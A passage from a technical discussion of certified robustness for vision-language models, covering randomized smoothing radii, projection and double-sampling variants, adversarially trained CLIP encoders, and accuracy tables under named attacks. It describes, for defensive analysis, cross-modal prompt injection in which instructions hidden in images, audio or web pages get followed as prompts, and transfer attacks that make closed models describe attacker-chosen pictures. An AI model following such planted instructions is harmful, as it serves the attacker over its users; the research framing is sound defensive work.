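*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts an argument by Cohen and colleagues that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Suppose we double a picture's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four. The noise on the four copies is independent, so averaging each block halves the noise's standard deviation. A model that does this averaging can tolerate twice the noise, which doubles the L2 radius. The L-infinity radius stays the same because it is the L2 radius divided by $\sqrt d$, which also doubles.

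This doesn't contradict Yang, Duan and colleagues' theorem, because their usefulness condition excludes it. They call the condition very mild, but two pictures are 1 apart in the L-infinity norm if a single colour value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and few tasks depend on such a small difference. Noise that grows with the resolution hides that difference while large objects remain visible. The argument fails for fine detail such as small print, because averaging would remove the detail the model needs to read it. Higher resolution therefore does no harm at best, and only if the model stays accurate under the extra noise. Without a denoiser, CLIP performs poorly under even modest noise.

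The theorems also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, add the gradient, which describes how quickly the vote share changes as the image moves. Suppose 90% of the votes agree and $\sigma=0.5$, which gives a radius of 0.64. The worst case behind that number is a half-space, for which the vote share falls steeply in one direction. If measurements show that the share is level at this picture, a half-space no longer fits. The worst remaining model puts the rival class beyond two parallel planes on opposite sides of the picture, with 5% of the noisy copies beyond each. The radius then rises to about

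$$0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.95)\approx0.82.$$

This gain is the same for any number of pixels, so the gradient alone cannot make up for a loss that grows with $\sqrt d$. Mohapatra and colleagues say their framework could provide a way around the impossibility results, but getting around them would probably require information beyond the gradient. According to Yang, Duan and colleagues, an earlier algorithm that collects much more information about the base model is 100 times slower than one that uses vote shares alone.

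*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also uses votes under a second noise distribution. Its main theorem shows that, under assumptions the paper describes as mild, the certified L2 radius can grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. The L-infinity radius would then no longer shrink as resolution increases. But the growth rate does not determine the radius for a given picture, and the assumptions about the base model would have to hold for CLIP or LLaVA.

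*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the picture onto a subspace with far fewer dimensions and adds the noise there. Changes perpendicular to the subspace then have no effect, whatever their size. The noise also affects fewer dimensions, so a classifier may tolerate more of it. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the certified regions are orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of earlier smoothing methods.

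Volume is a poor measure of protection in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a ball in 3,072 dimensions grows tenfold in volume if its radius grows by 0.075%. An attacker will choose the region's narrowest direction. Brightening every value equally is a smooth change, so a useful subspace probably contains it, and projection would then leave its L2 norm unchanged. Projection removes some directions of attack but does not necessarily enlarge the guaranteed L-infinity radius.

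### Changes that no small radius covers

Many attacks are not small in any norm. Black lettering that covers 400 pixels of a white background changes 1,200 colour values from 1 to 0, so the change has an L2 norm of about 35. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 28. A certificate with an L2 radius of 3 covers changes from black to white in at most three pixels.

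A much larger radius would not solve this, because the ball would then include images with a different correct answer. An L2 ball of radius 12.2, just large enough to cover a change of 8/255 in every channel value, also contains images in which 49 pixels have changed from black to white. That can be enough to turn one small digit into another, and a model that reads signs should then change its answer. Covering lettering and patches requires a different threat model, such as the one in *CertVLA*, which uses masks to cover any change within a square of known size.

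Some attacks have no clean original from which to measure a distance. In what Jain and colleagues call cross-modal prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an image or sound recording, and the model follows them as if they were part of the prompt. Instructions in a document or web page work similarly when an assistant reads it. The attacker may have written the whole page, in which case there is no clean version for a certificate to protect.

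The bank-robbery request from the first section has the same problem, because the person making the request also chooses the picture and can start from one that no certificate covers. Small-radius certificates are more relevant when an attacker alters a picture supplied by someone else, such as a camera image or a product photograph, and a visible change would be noticed.

Of the 65 works in Jain and colleagues' survey, 20 study attacks that make answers wrong, 21 study attacks on safety training, 14 study attacks that take control of the model's behaviour or its instructions, and 11 study attacks on the training data, with one work counted twice. A smoothing certificate does not protect against attacks on the training data, since it may only prove that a manipulated model keeps its manipulated answer.

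These figures count peer-reviewed papers, not incidents, and group attacks by aim rather than by form, so they cannot show how often attacks on deployed models use lettering, patches or planted instructions instead of small pixel changes. Small pixel changes may well be more common in research than in real attacks, because they are easy to define and measure.

However, small pixel changes do work against commercial models. Xia and colleagues cite two attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, that made closed models describe a picture of the attacker's choice in over 90% of cases. The attackers optimised the changes on several openly available encoders and used them on models whose parameters they could not see. Of the 65 works in the survey, 36 also assume an attacker who has no access to the model's internals. Smoothing certificates cover these attackers too, but only for changes within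 the certified radius.

### Encoders trained on attacked pictures

The main alternative that doesn't prove robustness is adversarial training of CLIP's image encoder, as in FARE and TeCoA. Xia and colleagues also ran their LLaVA classification test with both of these encoders. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/255, which allows a change of about 36 in the L2 norm across the whole image. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy in percent.

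| Encoder | No attack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 92.4 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| FARE | 93.4 | 55.4 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| TeCoA | 88.2 | 67.4 | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| FARE with smoothing and booster | 93.4 | 75.6 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| TeCoA with smoothing and booster | 88.2 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| Original with smoothing and booster | 92.4 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 87.0 |

Adversarial training clearly helps against changes too large for smoothing to certify, and on this test FARE loses no accuracy on unaltered images. The benefit was smaller on 100 multiple-choice science questions with pictures, where FOA-Attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 54% to 22% with the original encoder, from 49% to 32% with FARE and from 38% to 31% with TeCoA.

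But the measured robustness depends on the attack. FARE's accuracy is 55.4% under M-Attack and less than half of that under FOA-Attack, although both attacks are allowed to change the picture by the same amount. Each figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack could reduce accuracy further. Xia and colleagues also ran these tests to promote their own defence, which has the highest accuracy under every attack in the table.

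Adversarial training does not automatically prepare an encoder for smoothing either. When Xia and colleagues added random noise to the pictures, LLaVA classified 80.4% correctly with the original encoder, 72.8% with the adversarially trained encoder FARE and 59.2% with TeCoA, another adversarially trained encoder. Training on small changes chosen by an attacker seems to have made these encoders worse at handling large random ones. The booster raised accuracy to 91.8% with FARE and 86.8% with TeCoA.

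### Small proofs and broken defences

One view is that certificates address the wrong threat. They cover changes of a third of a brightness step, while published attacks use 8 or 16 steps, and they do not cover lettering, patches or planted instructions. Nirala and colleagues, who certified CLIP themselves, call certificates for norms other than L2 too small to be useful because of the factor $1/\sqrt d$. They add that smoothing usually gives smaller radii than those at which unproven defences appear to work.

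In support of the other view, Yang, Duan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that later attacks had broken most of the unproven defences in the literature. Some of these had only hidden the gradients that attackers use to find a harmful change, so they looked strong until somebody searched in another way. Adversarial training, which Nirala and colleagues call the most successful of the unproven approaches, has a better record than the group as a whole. A stronger attack on the encoders in the table would be more likely to lower their accuracy further than to show that the training had no effect.

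Xia and colleagues' results include a warning sign of this kind. They attacked a smoothed CLIP classifier with the booster, using L2 changes between 0.5 and 16. A change of size 16 in a picture of 224 pixels is equivalent to ten brightness steps in every value. Accuracy under the stronger attack was 86.8% at size 0.5 and still 84.8% at size 16, a suspiciously small drop for an attack 32 times as large. The attack was designed to turn CLIP's image vector away from its clean direction, and at size 16 only 0.6% of the vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.5. An attack designed to change the label instead might do far more damage.

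At a change of size 1, this classifier's true accuracy is between 53.0% (the certified accuracy) and 87.0% (the accuracy under attack). At size 8, about five brightness steps per value, no certificate is possible with $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 votes, and the attack left 86.6% of the answers correct, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 86.6%.
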